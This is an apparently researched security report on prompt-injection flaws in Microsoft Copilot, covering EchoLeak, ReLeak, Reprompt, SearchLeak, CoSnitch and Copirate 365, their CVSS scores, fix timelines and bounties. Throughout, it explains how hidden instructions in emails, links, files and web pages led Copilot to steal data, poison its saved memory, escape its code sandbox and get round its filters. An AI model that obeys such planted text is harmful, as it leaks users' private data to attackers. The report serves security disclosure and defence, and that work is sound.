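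*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions, and then past a filter that removes links from Copilot's answers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack could take any data in Copilot's context, meaning everything the model has available when it answers.

Aim called the technique "LLM scope violation", where LLM stands for large language model. In TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, the researchers argued that an "underprivileged email" from outside the company should not be able to relate to privileged data inside it.

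Aim also called EchoLeak the first zero-click AI vulnerability, but the software developer Simon Willison described it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. According to Willison, such attacks become possible when a system has access to private data, reads text from an attacker and has some way to send data out. A workplace assistant that answers questions about email needs the first two to be useful, so the way to send data out is the easiest part for Microsoft to remove.

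### From report to publication

Microsoft finished the fix in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and published the CVE on 11 June, the day Aim released its research. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* noted that Microsoft also added the flaw to its June list of security fixes, although customers had nothing to install.

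The finders complained that this took roughly five months. That is the time from report to publication, and the fix took about four months. An attack with several steps takes longer to fix properly than a simple bug, because an attacker may find a way around a single blocked step. The complaint still seems fair, because Microsoft could repair Copilot on its own servers without waiting for customers. Until it did, a company could be exposed just by using the default settings, as the title of Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* indicates.

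Microsoft reserved the CVE number for EchoLeak on 9 April, two months before it published anything (GCVE, 2025). It may already have decided by then that EchoLeak deserved a CVE, but vendors also reserve numbers in advance, so the date is only weak evidence of that.

Microsoft said that attackers had not accessed any customer's data through EchoLeak. Outsiders have to take this largely on trust, since the best evidence would be in Microsoft's server logs.

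### Why EchoLeak has two CVSS scores

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3. NIST, the US standards agency, gave it 7.5 in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Both published a vector, the list of properties from which the CVSS formula calculates a score. These are the two vectors, with the number that CVSS version 3.1 assigns to each property.

| Property | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
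| Attack vector (AV) | Network, 0.85 | Network, 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low, 0.77 | Low, 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None, 0.85 | None, 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | None, 0.85 | None, 0.85 |
| Confidentiality (C) | High, 0.56 | High, 0.56 |
| Integrity (I) | Low, 0.22 | None, 0 |
| Availability (A) | None, 0 | None, 0 |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |

The formula has one part for how easy the attack is and another for how much harm it does. The first part is the same in both cases:

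Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The second part starts by combining the three kinds of harm into an impact sub-score (ISS):

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Scope has no number of its own. It determines which version of the remaining formula applies.

If scope is unchanged:

- Impact = 6.42 × ISS
- Score = Impact + Exploitability

If scope is changed:

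- Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)<sup>15</sup>
- Score = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability)

CVSS rounds the result up to one decimal place and caps it at 10. A flaw with no impact scores 0.

With NVD's vector, the ISS is 0.56 because the only harm is to confidentiality. The impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595. Adding 3.887 gives 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5.

With Microsoft's vector, the impact sub-score (ISS) is 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 = 0.6568. The impact is 7.52 × 0.6278 − 3.25 × 0.6368<sup>15</sup>, or 4.717. Adding the exploitability score of 3.887 and multiplying by 1.08 gives 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3.

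The next table separates the effects of the two disagreements.

| | Integrity: none | Integrity: low |
|---|---|---|
| Scope unchanged | 7.5 (NVD) | 8.2 |
| Scope changed | 8.6 | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

Scope accounts for more of the gap. Changing it alone adds 1.1 points to NVD's score, while changing integrity alone adds 0.7.

In CVSS, scope is changed when a flaw in one component harms something under a different security authority. There is a good case that EchoLeak changed scope, because the flaw was in Copilot but the attacker could take emails and documents that other Microsoft services store and protect with their own access rules. The case for leaving scope unchanged is that Copilot leaked only data it was already allowed to read.

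The record doesn't include NIST's reasons for its score. In a May 2025 comparison of its scores with another supplier's, NVD (2025) explained one change of scope with the words "Security boundary cross identified". In its one-sentence public description of EchoLeak, Microsoft says only that AI command injection lets an attacker disclose information over a network, and doesn't mention a boundary or altered data. If NIST's analysts relied on that sentence, it would explain their score of 7.5.

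Microsoft's integrity score is harder to defend, because EchoLeak stole data without changing any. Perhaps Microsoft counted the attacker's control over Copilot's answer as a small loss of integrity. But every prompt injection would then involve some such loss, and Microsoft has not scored them all that way.

STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) covers a Copilot leak from October 2025 with the same vector and 9.3 score as EchoLeak. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26164* (2026) covers another from May 2026, with a score of 7.5 and the vector that NIST had used for EchoLeak. The lower score seems to be Microsoft's own, because Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26164* (2026) reproduces a CVE record that gives the same score and lists Microsoft as the assigner. The attacks may have differed, or Microsoft may have adopted NIST's view, but the one-sentence descriptions of the attacks are too similar to tell. MSRC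 rated all three leaks Critical.

Companies use CVSS scores mainly to decide what to patch first, so the gap between 7.5 and 9.3 made little practical difference for a flaw that customers couldn't patch. The automated exploitation forecast in the GCVE record fits hosted services even less well. In November 2026, eighteen months after Microsoft had finalised the fix, the forecast chance of EchoLeak being exploited within 30 days was still 7%.

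### ReLeak

Cato Networks, a network security company, bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim's researchers became part of Cato AI Labs. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each began as EchoLeak did, with an unread email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary request, but they differed in how the data got out.

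| Way out | CVE | Fixed in 2026 | MSRC severity | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image loaded through Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November | Not public | Not public |
| File that Copilot created | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November | Not public | Not public |
| Copilot's code interpreter | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September | Critical | 8.6 |

In the Bing attack, Copilot put confidential data into the address of an image. When the user's browser loaded the image, Microsoft's Bing servers fetched it from the attacker's server, sending the data there in the request. The browser contacted only Microsoft, so a defence that trusts Microsoft's addresses would presumably not have stopped the attack.

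The attack through files worked without the browser. Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document to the company's cloud storage, with the data hidden in a link. Microsoft's background processing later read the document and contacted the link's address. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in Cato's tests this happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. Closing the chat after noticing something odd would not have prevented the leak.

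The third attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs short Python programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Microsoft promises in its documentation that no network traffic can enter or leave the sandbox, but Cato's researchers sent data from it straight to an outside server. Agents that customers build in Copilot Studio can also use the interpreter, but Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed the flaw there.

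Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. The published dates don't show which report came first, so Microsoft took between four and seven weeks to fix the code interpreter and between about 12 and 16 weeks to fix the other two. Microsoft may have fixed the code interpreter first because it was the most direct route, or because blocking a sandbox's traffic is easier than changing how Bing fetches images. Cato knew of no affected customers.

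*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports a Critical rating for the code interpreter flaw. This must be the MSRC severity rating, because a CVSS score of 8.6 is classed as "high". The CVE numbers for the other two flaws were still only reserved when Cato published, 18 days after the last fix, so the public learned about both flaws from the finders before Microsoft had filled in the records.

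Neither Antipov nor Faisal mentions a bounty. The reports came after Microsoft introduced In Scope by Default, so a Critical flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot was eligible for a bounty in principle. If MSRC rated all three flaws Critical and paid the current standard award of $5,000 for each, Cato would have received $15,000.

### Whether asking Copilot counts as interaction

EchoLeak and the three ReLeak attacks all require the victim to use Copilot. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) summarizes a report by the news site BleepingComputer that the attacker's email waits in the inbox until the user makes a request. None of the four attacks is "zero-click" in the sense often used for phones, where a message takes over the device on arrival.

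The security company Varonis pointed out this difference when it described Reprompt, its own one-click attack on consumer Copilot. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Reprompt*, the attack differs from EchoLeak in that the user doesn't have to enter a prompt. It starts as soon as the victim clicks, whereas an EchoLeak email might have sat in an inbox for weeks before a user's question led Copilot to retrieve it.

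CVSS 3.1 treats user interaction as required if someone other than the attacker must act before the attack can succeed. Taken literally, this includes asking Copilot a question, yet Microsoft and NIST both chose "none" for EchoLeak. NIST's standard explanation for marking interaction as required mentions web browsing, clicking links and handling files, and questions to an assistant don't fit any of these examples. When NIST finds no such interaction, it can change the entry to "none" with the explanation "User Interaction not identified", as NVD (2025) did for one flaw.

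If Microsoft and NVD had both rated user interaction as "required", its value in the formula would have been 0.62 instead of 0.85. Microsoft's score for EchoLeak would have fallen from 9.3 to 8.2, and NVD's from 7.5 to 6.5. EchoLeak would also have dropped from Critical to Important under the bug bar, so Microsoft's promise of a CVE would not have covered it. NVD and Microsoft did disagree about user interaction for SearchLeak, a one-click attack that NVD scored 7.5 and Microsoft 6.5, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails*.

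Antipov reports that the score for ReLeak's code interpreter flaw was originally 7.4 and later rose to 8.6. If scope is changed, confidentiality impact is high, integrity and availability impact are "none", and the attack is otherwise as easy as EchoLeak, the formula gives 7.4 with user interaction and 8.6 without it. The simplest explanation is that the victim's request to Copilot was counted as user interaction in the first assessment but not in the second, though other vectors can produce the same two scores.

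The second assessment seems right for a severity rating. Companies can train employees to be wary of links and attachments, and a careful employee may avoid a one-click attack. But being careful doesn't protect anyone from EchoLeak while they use the product for its purpose, which is to answer questions. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) notes that the victim of a ReLeak attack doesn't approve anything either.

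The term "zero-click" doesn't indicate how long an attack takes or how likely it is to work. An attacker needs Copilot to retrieve one particular email from a mailbox that may contain thousands, and has to guess what the victim will ask about. Sending more emails improves the chance of success, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, marked EchoLeak as an attack that can be automated.

CVSS version 4.0, published in 2023, has a category that would suit these attacks better. It divides required user interaction into active and passive, and passive interaction covers what people do in normal use of a system, without overriding any warning. The bug bar has no such middle category, so MSRC has to treat a question to Copilot either like a click on an attacker's link or as no interaction, which is the more accurate of the two.

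### One weakness, four CVE numbers

EchoLeak and the three ReLeak attacks have four CVE numbers between them, but in all four Copilot followed instructions in a stranger's email. Faisal reports that Microsoft's protections against injected instructions blocked none of the ReLeak attacks. Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

Cato sells products that protect companies' AI systems, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its researchers also directed AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempts, which may not have been possible for EchoLeak. Cato may have found three attacks where there had been one partly because the agents made the search easier. But the conclusion is hard to dispute about the injection itself, because a hidden instruction in an email still worked more than a year after Microsoft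 had fixed EchoLeak.

It makes sense for the engineers to treat each attack as a separate flaw, because they can close a route through Bing, test that it is closed and record a date. A CVE for the model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads might stay open for years, because they can't fix that tendency in the same way.

Separate ratings are less informative for customers, because each describes how bad one leak could be, while an attacker needs only one open route. Microsoft adds possible routes whenever it gives Copilot a new ability. For example, its abilities to create documents and run code both became ways to steal data.

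The dates of the ReLeak fixes show that a single record can mislead. After 17 September 2026, a security manager could correctly conclude that Microsoft had closed the leak through the code interpreter. But for the next eight weeks, an attacker could still have taken the data out through a generated document or image by sending much the same email with different instructions.

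## Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch, data theft with one click

EchoLeak and ReLeak started with an email that Copilot read, but an attacker can also put instructions in a link. Copilot, like many search engines, accepted a query as part of its web address, so a link could open Copilot in the victim's signed-in account with the attacker's text entered as the request. Varonis Threat Labs, the research team of the security company Varonis, found three attacks of this kind and calls the technique parameter-to-prompt injection.

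In these attacks, Copilot receives the injected text as the user's own request rather than hidden in material it fetches. Even a model that perfectly separated requests from documents would therefore follow it.

| | Reprompt | SearchLeak | CoSnitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Consumer Copilot | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Consumer Copilot |
| Reported | 31 August 2025 | Not public | December 2025 |
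| Fixed | 13 January 2026 | By 4 June 2026 | 18 August 2026 |
| CVE | None | CVE-2026-42824 | CVE-2026-24301 |
| MSRC severity | Not public | Critical | Critical |
| Microsoft's CVSS score | None published | 6.5 | 8.8 |

Varonis doesn't mention a bounty in its accounts of the three attacks.

### Reprompt

Copilot removed private details from a web address before fetching the page, but only on the first attempt. Varonis says it got around this safeguard by telling Copilot to do everything twice. Copilot removed a secret phrase from the first request but sent it in the second.

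The prompt in the link also told Copilot to keep following instructions from the attacker's server. Through the server, the attacker could request the victim's location, then the files the victim had opened that day, then a summary of the last conversation, basing each request on the previous answer, so nobody could tell from the link what the attacker would take. The exchange continued even if the victim closed the Copilot tab.

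According to Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, Varonis reported Reprompt on 31 August 2025 and Microsoft fixed it on 13 January 2026, four and a half months later. Consumer Copilot is a hosted service, so the fix probably didn't require users to install anything, although Red Hot Cyber urged readers to install Microsoft's monthly security update, released the same day.

iTnews' *Microsoft patches single-click Copilot data stealing attack* reported that Reprompt did not receive a CVE. Microsoft hasn't published the flaw's severity rating, but it had promised CVEs for critical cloud flaws since June 2024, so MSRC probably rated Reprompt Important, the AI bug bar's rating for data theft that needs a click. In May 2026, Microsoft offered $4,000 for a high-quality report of an Important flaw in consumer Copilot if it classed the flaw as inference manipulation, or $6,000 if it classed it as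 information disclosure.

In a statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *New ‘Reprompt’ Attack Silently Siphons Microsoft Copilot Data*, Microsoft said it had "rolled out protections that address the scenario described" and was adding safeguards against similar techniques. Varonis correctly told companies that Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, but the technique behind the attack turned out to work there too.

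### SearchLeak

*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack on the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot, where employees look for company emails, meetings and files. Taler, a researcher at Varonis, was surprised that the technique from Reprompt worked on a product that was supposed to have stronger safeguards.

The search page treated the query in the link as instructions, so an attacker could make Copilot find an email and put its subject line into the address of an image. Microsoft's safeguard turned such images into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished its answer. The browser displays an answer as it arrives, so it had already requested the image by then.

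The page could load images only from approved sites, which kept the browser from contacting the attacker directly. But Bing was on the list, and its image search fetches pictures from any address a visitor gives it. The browser sent the image request to Bing, and Bing's servers passed the subject line to the attacker's server.

The attack needed all of these weaknesses, so fixing any one of them would have stopped it. Microsoft hasn't disclosed which it fixed. In the summer of 2026, after the SearchLeak fix, Cato's researchers still got data out through a Bing image. Microsoft may have left that route partly open, or Cato may have used a different Bing feature.

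An email subject line is useful to an attacker because it often contains a one-time login code. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* points out that such codes can stay valid for several minutes. The attacker could also reach calendar entries and any indexed files the victim was allowed to open.

Microsoft published the CVE on 4 June 2026. The date of the report isn't public, so outsiders can't calculate how long the fix took. The CVE record shows that Microsoft reserved the number on 30 April, so it may well have had the report by then. The bounty is also uncertain. If Varonis reported the flaw after In Scope by Default took effect in December 2025, a Critical rating would have made it eligible, and the current standard award is $5,000.

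### Where the 6.5 and the 7.5 come from

Microsoft gave SearchLeak a CVSS score of 6.5, and NIST gave it 7.5 in the National Vulnerability Database. The Hacker News reported both scores in June 2026 without explaining the difference.

Microsoft and NIST agreed that an attack works over a network, is easy to carry out, needs no prior access rights, leaves scope unchanged and harms only confidentiality, to a high degree. They disagreed about whether it needs user interaction. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists user interaction as "required", while the vector behind the 7.5 score, reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46401* (2026), lists it as "none".

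NIST's vector is the same as the one it gave EchoLeak, so it produces the same 7.5. If interaction is required, the last factor in exploitability falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and nothing else changes:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 + 3.595 = 6.430, which rounds up to 6.5.

The one entry therefore accounts for the whole point.

The CVE's change history shows that NIST added its own vector to the National Vulnerability Database on 8 June, four days after Microsoft's. The Next Web disputed that the database had given a 7.5, possibly because it mixed up NIST's score with Microsoft's, which the database also displays.

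Microsoft's entry is correct, because the attack requires the victim to click. NIST made its assessment a week before the press described the attack, and Microsoft's one-sentence description doesn't mention a link. But Microsoft's vector was already in the record, so NIST's analysts could have seen that interaction was required.

### Why MSRC may have rated it Critical

Under the bug bar, an injection that steals another user's data after one or more clicks is rated Important. But MSRC rated SearchLeak Critical, and Microsoft gives no reason in its record.

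Other Copilot flaws show that this was not a slip. All the flaws below have "required" as Microsoft's entry for user interaction.

| CVE | Product | Microsoft's CVSS score | MSRC severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-21521 | Copilot in Word | 7.4 | Critical |
| CVE-2026-24299 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 5.3 | Critical |
| CVE-2026-26136 | Consumer Copilot | 6.5 | Critical |
| CVE-2026-26133 | Microsoft 365 Copilot apps | 7.1 | Important |

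The ratings for the first two come from STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21521* (2026) and *CVE-2026-24299* (2026). The ratings for CVE-2026-26136 differ in the same way as those for SearchLeak. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26136* (2026) gives 7.5 with no user interaction required, while Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26136* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's rating of 6.5 with user interaction required.

The table can't show how often MSRC departs from the bug bar, because under Microsoft's CVE policy most one-click flaws in hosted services that MSRC rated Important would be missing from the table, as Reprompt is. CVE-2026-26133 is included because customers had to update their apps.

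"Interaction" may mean different things in the two systems. In CVSS it can include asking Copilot an ordinary question, which MSRC apparently didn't count for EchoLeak. That could explain some of the Critical ratings in the table, but it doesn't explain SearchLeak, where the victim clicks an attacker's link and the bug bar explicitly mentions clicks.

MSRC may instead have treated the bug bar as a guideline, as it is free to do, and considered how easy the flaw was to exploit. SearchLeak needed one click on a genuine Microsoft link, and the attacker needed no account. MSRC may also have rated the flaw partly under its table for online services, since two of the three weaknesses were ordinary web bugs. But Microsoft filed the CVE under command injection, which fits the AI weakness better than the web bugs, so ease of exploitation seems the more likely reason.

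### CoSnitch

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a third attack, again on consumer Copilot. By then, a prompt in a link only filled in the text box, and the user still had to press Enter. Varonis found an undocumented setting that, when added to the link, made Copilot run the prompt as soon as the page loaded.

They learned of the setting by asking Copilot why a prompt couldn't run automatically and basing further questions on its refusals. While explaining which features Microsoft had disabled, Copilot named the setting, which still worked. That answer made the attack possible, but by itself it would probably have no severity under the bug bar, because it reveals nothing about another user.

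Once running, the prompt could make Copilot search any service the victim had connected, such as Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar. In one test Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. Copilot then put the stolen text into a web address and fetched that address, just as it fetches a page a user asks it to summarize. The prompt ran to the end even if the victim closed the tab immediately.

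Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it eight months later, on 18 August 2026. That is a long time for a flaw on Microsoft's own servers, and nearly twice as long as Reprompt took. Microsoft had reserved the CVE number by 21 January 2026, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24301* (2026). Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

Microsoft credits Lior Adar of Varonis, Spandan Pokhrel, and Anshuman Goel of Microsoft with discovering the flaw. Only the first eligible submission earns a bounty, and Microsoft doesn't say who reported the flaw first. In May 2026, a high-quality report of a Critical flaw in consumer Copilot was worth $8,000 if Microsoft classified the flaw as inference manipulation, or $12,000 if it classified it as information disclosure.

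### Instructions that stay in Copilot's memory

Varonis also showed that an attacker could write instructions into the memory that Copilot keeps between conversations. In the demonstration, which didn't use the link, the victim asked Copilot to summarise a web page that contained hidden text. Copilot returned a normal-looking summary while saving the attacker's instruction. Varonis says a prompt in a link could also change this memory, but its tests of the link concentrated on data theft.

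The instruction stays until the user finds it in the memory settings and deletes it, even if they change their password or sign out. In one example, a planted memory made Copilot tell the user that a known vulnerability posed no risk, a response that counts only as a content issue under the bug bar.

CVSS has no entry for persistence either. The closest is integrity, which covers unauthorised changes to data. Microsoft rated the harm to both integrity and availability as high for CoSnitch. The scores below keep the other entries the same as for SearchLeak.

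| High impact on | CVSS score |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 6.5 |
| Confidentiality and integrity | 8.1 |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability | 8.8 |

If the memory changes are the reason for the integrity rating, they added 1.6 points. That would be a reasonable way to account for them, but Microsoft hasn't explained the rating. The availability rating is harder to understand, since nothing in Varonis' account would put Copilot out of service. Perhaps one of the other two finders showed Microsoft something that Varonis didn't.

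CISA also seems to have had doubts. It first described the technical impact of CoSnitch as partial, changed this to total on 27 August and changed it back the next day. NIST had not analysed the flaw by early September, so there was no independent score to compare with Microsoft's.

Microsoft also hasn't treated persistence consistently. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes attacks on Copilot, tracked as CVE-2026-24299, that combined planted memories with data theft. Microsoft recorded no harm to integrity for that CVE, and its score was 5.3. MSRC rated both flaws Critical.

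Microsoft's statement that customers need to do nothing about CoSnitch is correct for the link, which no longer works, but it may not be correct for saved memories. Blocking new memories doesn't delete old ones, so an instruction planted before 18 August could still be there unless Microsoft also cleaned up what Copilot had stored. Neither Microsoft nor Varonis mentions such a clean-up. Microsoft could easily have advised users to check their saved memories.

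### What a click reveals to the victim

An attack that requires a click gets a lower severity in the bug bar, presumably because the victim has a chance to avoid it. Companies train their employees to check where a link leads, but in all three Varonis attacks the link led to Microsoft's real Copilot page, so that check would have reassured them. Mail filters that rely on a link's domain would also have let it through.

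In ordinary phishing, the victim still has to type a password into a fake page, which gives them another chance to notice something wrong. The Copilot links opened a real page where the victim was already signed in, and the prompt ran at once. Varonis advises users to read a pre-filled prompt before it runs. That helps when Copilot waits for the user to press Enter, but it would not have helped here.

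Taler also recommends checking links to Microsoft 365 for long, encoded queries. Someone who knows what to look for might catch an attack this way, but most people would struggle because ordinary links to shared documents can also be long and unreadable.

The click is still an obstacle when the attacker wants one particular person, who may ignore the message. When any employee will do, the need for a click matters much less, and so does the injection's reliability. If a hundred people each have an independent 5% chance of clicking, there is about a 99.4% chance that at least one will.

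One-click attacks also have an advantage over zero-click ones like EchoLeak, which worked only once the victim asked a suitable question. A link gives the attacker some influence over when the attack starts. If the goal is to steal a login code that expires within minutes, this timing could matter more than avoiding the click.

The bug bar's phrase "one or more clicks" also covers both a Copilot that fills in the prompt and waits for Enter and one that runs the prompt on loading. The victim can see the prompt before it runs only in the first case. Stealing data is rated Important in both, so Microsoft could make the attack considerably harder without changing its rating. Severity ratings would be more informative if they depended on what the victim could see before acting. CVSS 4.0 comes closer to this, because a click on a genuine link with no warning would probably count as passive interaction.

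MSRC may already reason this way, since it rated SearchLeak and CoSnitch Critical. If so, researchers can't rely on the published rule to predict how it will rate a one-click leak. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, the standard award is $2,500 for an Important flaw and $5,000 for a Critical one. The rating can also determine whether Microsoft tells customers about the flaw.

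## Accepted Copilot leaks and what their finders received

A finder can sometimes change MSRC's rating by demonstrating more of the attack, as Johann Rehberger did in 2024 with a leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. His post *Microsoft Copilot*, on his blog Embrace The Red, gives the full timeline.

### Invisible characters in a link

Rehberger's attack started with an email or shared document that contained instructions for Copilot. When the victim asked Copilot about it, Copilot searched for more valuable data, such as an email with sales figures, and put the text into a link using Unicode tag characters, which correspond to ordinary letters and digits but are invisible on screen. Rehberger calls this ASCII smuggling. The victim saw a short link, and clicking it sent the hidden text to the attacker's server.

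On 17 January 2024, Rehberger reported only that Copilot was vulnerable to ASCII smuggling. MSRC closed the report the next day as low severity. He immediately objected that the severity would not be low if the technique were part of a longer attack, but got no response.

MSRC's first rating is defensible because invisible characters can't be used alone to steal data. Even if Copilot had displayed them, an attacker could still have put the data into the link and hoped the victim wouldn't look closely. But Microsoft's general severity system rates vulnerabilities by their worst theoretical outcome, and Rehberger had just pointed MSRC towards such an outcome.

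On 10 February Rehberger opened a new ticket with a complete attack that stole sales data, and Microsoft opened an internal case three days later. The characters still worked as they had in January. He had now combined them with Copilot's ability to search for more emails without asking the user and to show clickable links to outside sites. In March he also showed that the attack could steal login codes for Slack, a workplace chat service.

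Rehberger doesn't give the second rating. Under its 2023 procedure, MSRC sends only Important and Critical cases to the engineers, and this attack needed a click, so Important is the most likely rating.

Rehberger planned to present the attack at HackSpaceCon in April. Microsoft asked for time until the end of May, and he agreed to leave the attack out of his talk. In mid-May MSRC was still working on a "comprehensive fix". By 2 July Rehberger had tried the attack again and found that it no longer worked. He asked about the case that day and again on 27 July, when he said he intended to publish in August. MSRC then asked for a draft of his post and raised no concerns. He presented the attack on 24 August at another conference, HITCON.

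Copilot had apparently stopped displaying links, but Rehberger could not tell which of his recommendations Microsoft had followed. He asked for details so that other companies could learn from the fix, but MSRC didn't answer. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also raises the undisclosed fix as a concern. It calls the case a "realized" attack, though Rehberger describes only his own demonstrations.

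The finder's post mentions neither a CVE nor a payment. Under Microsoft's policy, a flaw that wasn't critical was not guaranteed a CVE, and this one probably wasn't critical. The Copilot bounty covered only consumer products.

### A diagram that looked like a login button

Cybersecurity News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* summarises Adam Logue's account of an attack that hid instructions in white text across several sheets of an Excel file. When a user asked Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise the file, Copilot searched for the user's recent emails and encoded their text in the link behind a login button, which it drew as a Mermaid diagram. The user supposedly had to log in to view sensitive content, but clicking the button sent the emails to the attacker. Logue took inspiration for the instructions from Microsoft's own research on detecting "task drift", in which a model departs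 from the task its user set.

Logue submitted the report on 15 August 2025, after talking to MSRC staff at the hacker conference DEF CON. MSRC had trouble reproducing the attack, so he sent videos. MSRC confirmed the flaw on 8 September, 24 days after the report. Microsoft says this usually takes about two weeks.

Microsoft had fixed the leak by 26 September, six weeks after the report, whereas it took four months to fix EchoLeak. It fixed this leak by removing the clickable links from Copilot's diagrams, a minor feature that was presumably easier to remove than to make safe.

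Logue received no bounty because, according to daily.dev, Microsoft 365 Copilot was out of scope at the time. MSRC had accepted the flaw and engineers had fixed it, so the refusal did not reflect the quality of the finding.

The timing cost him money. The leak needed a click, so it would be rated Important under the AI bug bar. That summer, Microsoft was probably offering $4,000 to $6,000 for a good report of an Important leak in consumer Copilot. Under the current standard award, he could have received $2,500. Cybersecurity News doesn't mention a CVE either, and Microsoft's policy didn't promise one for an Important flaw of this kind.

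### Copirate 365

Three weeks after the Mermaid fix, Rehberger reported another leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. This one received both a bounty and a CVE identifier, CVE-2026-24299. He presented it at DEF CON in Singapore under the name Copirate 365 and published a written version on Embrace The Red.

Copilot's chat had gained a preview for web pages that Copilot wrote. A filter removed ordinary images from these pages because they could leak data. Rehberger asked Copilot for other ways to load outside content, and it found one that the filter had missed. Some versions of Copilot still blocked that route with a list of approved sites, but the list for fonts was looser, so a page could request a font from the attacker's server with the stolen text in the address.

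The preview normally opened only when the user switched to it, but the planted instructions could make Copilot open it. In one demonstration, the victim had a malicious shared document open in Word and typed only "hi there" to Copilot. Copilot then found an email containing a code and leaked it.

The table compares how MSRC handled Rehberger's two reports. The days count from the first report in each case.

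| | ASCII smuggling, 2024 | Copirate 365, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| MSRC's first response | Closed as low severity after 1 day | Internal case after 2 days |
| Finder showed the full attack | After 24 days | After 34 days |
| Attack no longer worked | By day 167 | Fix complete on day 140 |
| MSRC severity | Low, then not public | Critical |
| CVE | None mentioned | Published on day 154 |
| Bounty | None mentioned | Awarded on day 62 |

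In both cases Rehberger started with part of an attack and completed it later. MSRC closed the first case in January 2024, but in October 2025 it kept the second open while he added to it, which suited him much better. The second report was stronger from the start because it described a way to send requests to an outside server, whereas the first described only a way to hide text. The different handling therefore doesn't prove that MSRC had become more patient.

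Microsoft did not clearly fix this leak faster than the earlier one. It confirmed the leak on 12 November, paid on 17 December and finished the fix on 5 March 2026. The earlier attack stopped working within 143 days of its complete demonstration in February 2024, and possibly much sooner.

### Which rule paid for it

Rehberger gives the date of the bounty but not the amount or the programme. Microsoft announced In Scope by Default, which covers critical flaws in all its online services, in the same month. Taken strictly, that policy should not have helped him, because he had reported the leak in October and Microsoft's terms exclude flaws reported before their product was covered.

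Logue and Rehberger reported leaks in the same assistant two months apart, and only Rehberger was paid. Microsoft may have applied the new policy generously, or treated Rehberger's leak as a flaw in one of the office products that already had a bounty, since he had demonstrated it in Word and Excel. Microsoft also reserves some discretion over awards. Rehberger's attack was more severe because it didn't need a click, but Microsoft didn't give severity as its reason for not paying Logue.

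### A Critical flaw with a score of 5.3

Copirate 365 fits the bug bar's definition of Critical well, since the victim only has to use Copilot. Microsoft's CVSS score is nevertheless the lowest of the Copilot flaws compared so far. STAR Labs reproduces the vector, which differs from the one for SearchLeak in a single entry, with attack complexity rated high instead of low. That lowers one factor from 0.77 to 0.44:

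8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.62 + 3.595 = 5.215, which rounds up to 5.3.

The score would have been 6.5 with low complexity. In CVSS, high complexity means that success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control. Microsoft may have rated the complexity high because the lists of approved sites varied between the products that contain Copilot, but this is a weak reason, since Rehberger reports that the font route worked in many of those products.

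The 0.62 applies because Microsoft recorded user interaction as required. It had recorded no required interaction for EchoLeak, although the victim there also just used Copilot. One difference is that an EchoLeak email could sit unread in the inbox, while Rehberger's victim was working in the attacker's document. According to GCVE (2026), CISA also judged that attackers could not automate Copirate 365, although it had marked EchoLeak as automatable. A company that sorts flaws by score would put Copirate 365 far below EchoLeak, even though MSRC rated both Critical and both could leak whatever the victim was allowed to read.

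### What the public record leaves out

Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 21 January 2026 and published the record on 19 March, two weeks after the fix. In June, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-26352 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2026) still said there was no information about a newer version with a fix. Copilot is a hosted service, so customers don't install new versions, and an administrator could easily have read this as a warning that the leak was still open.

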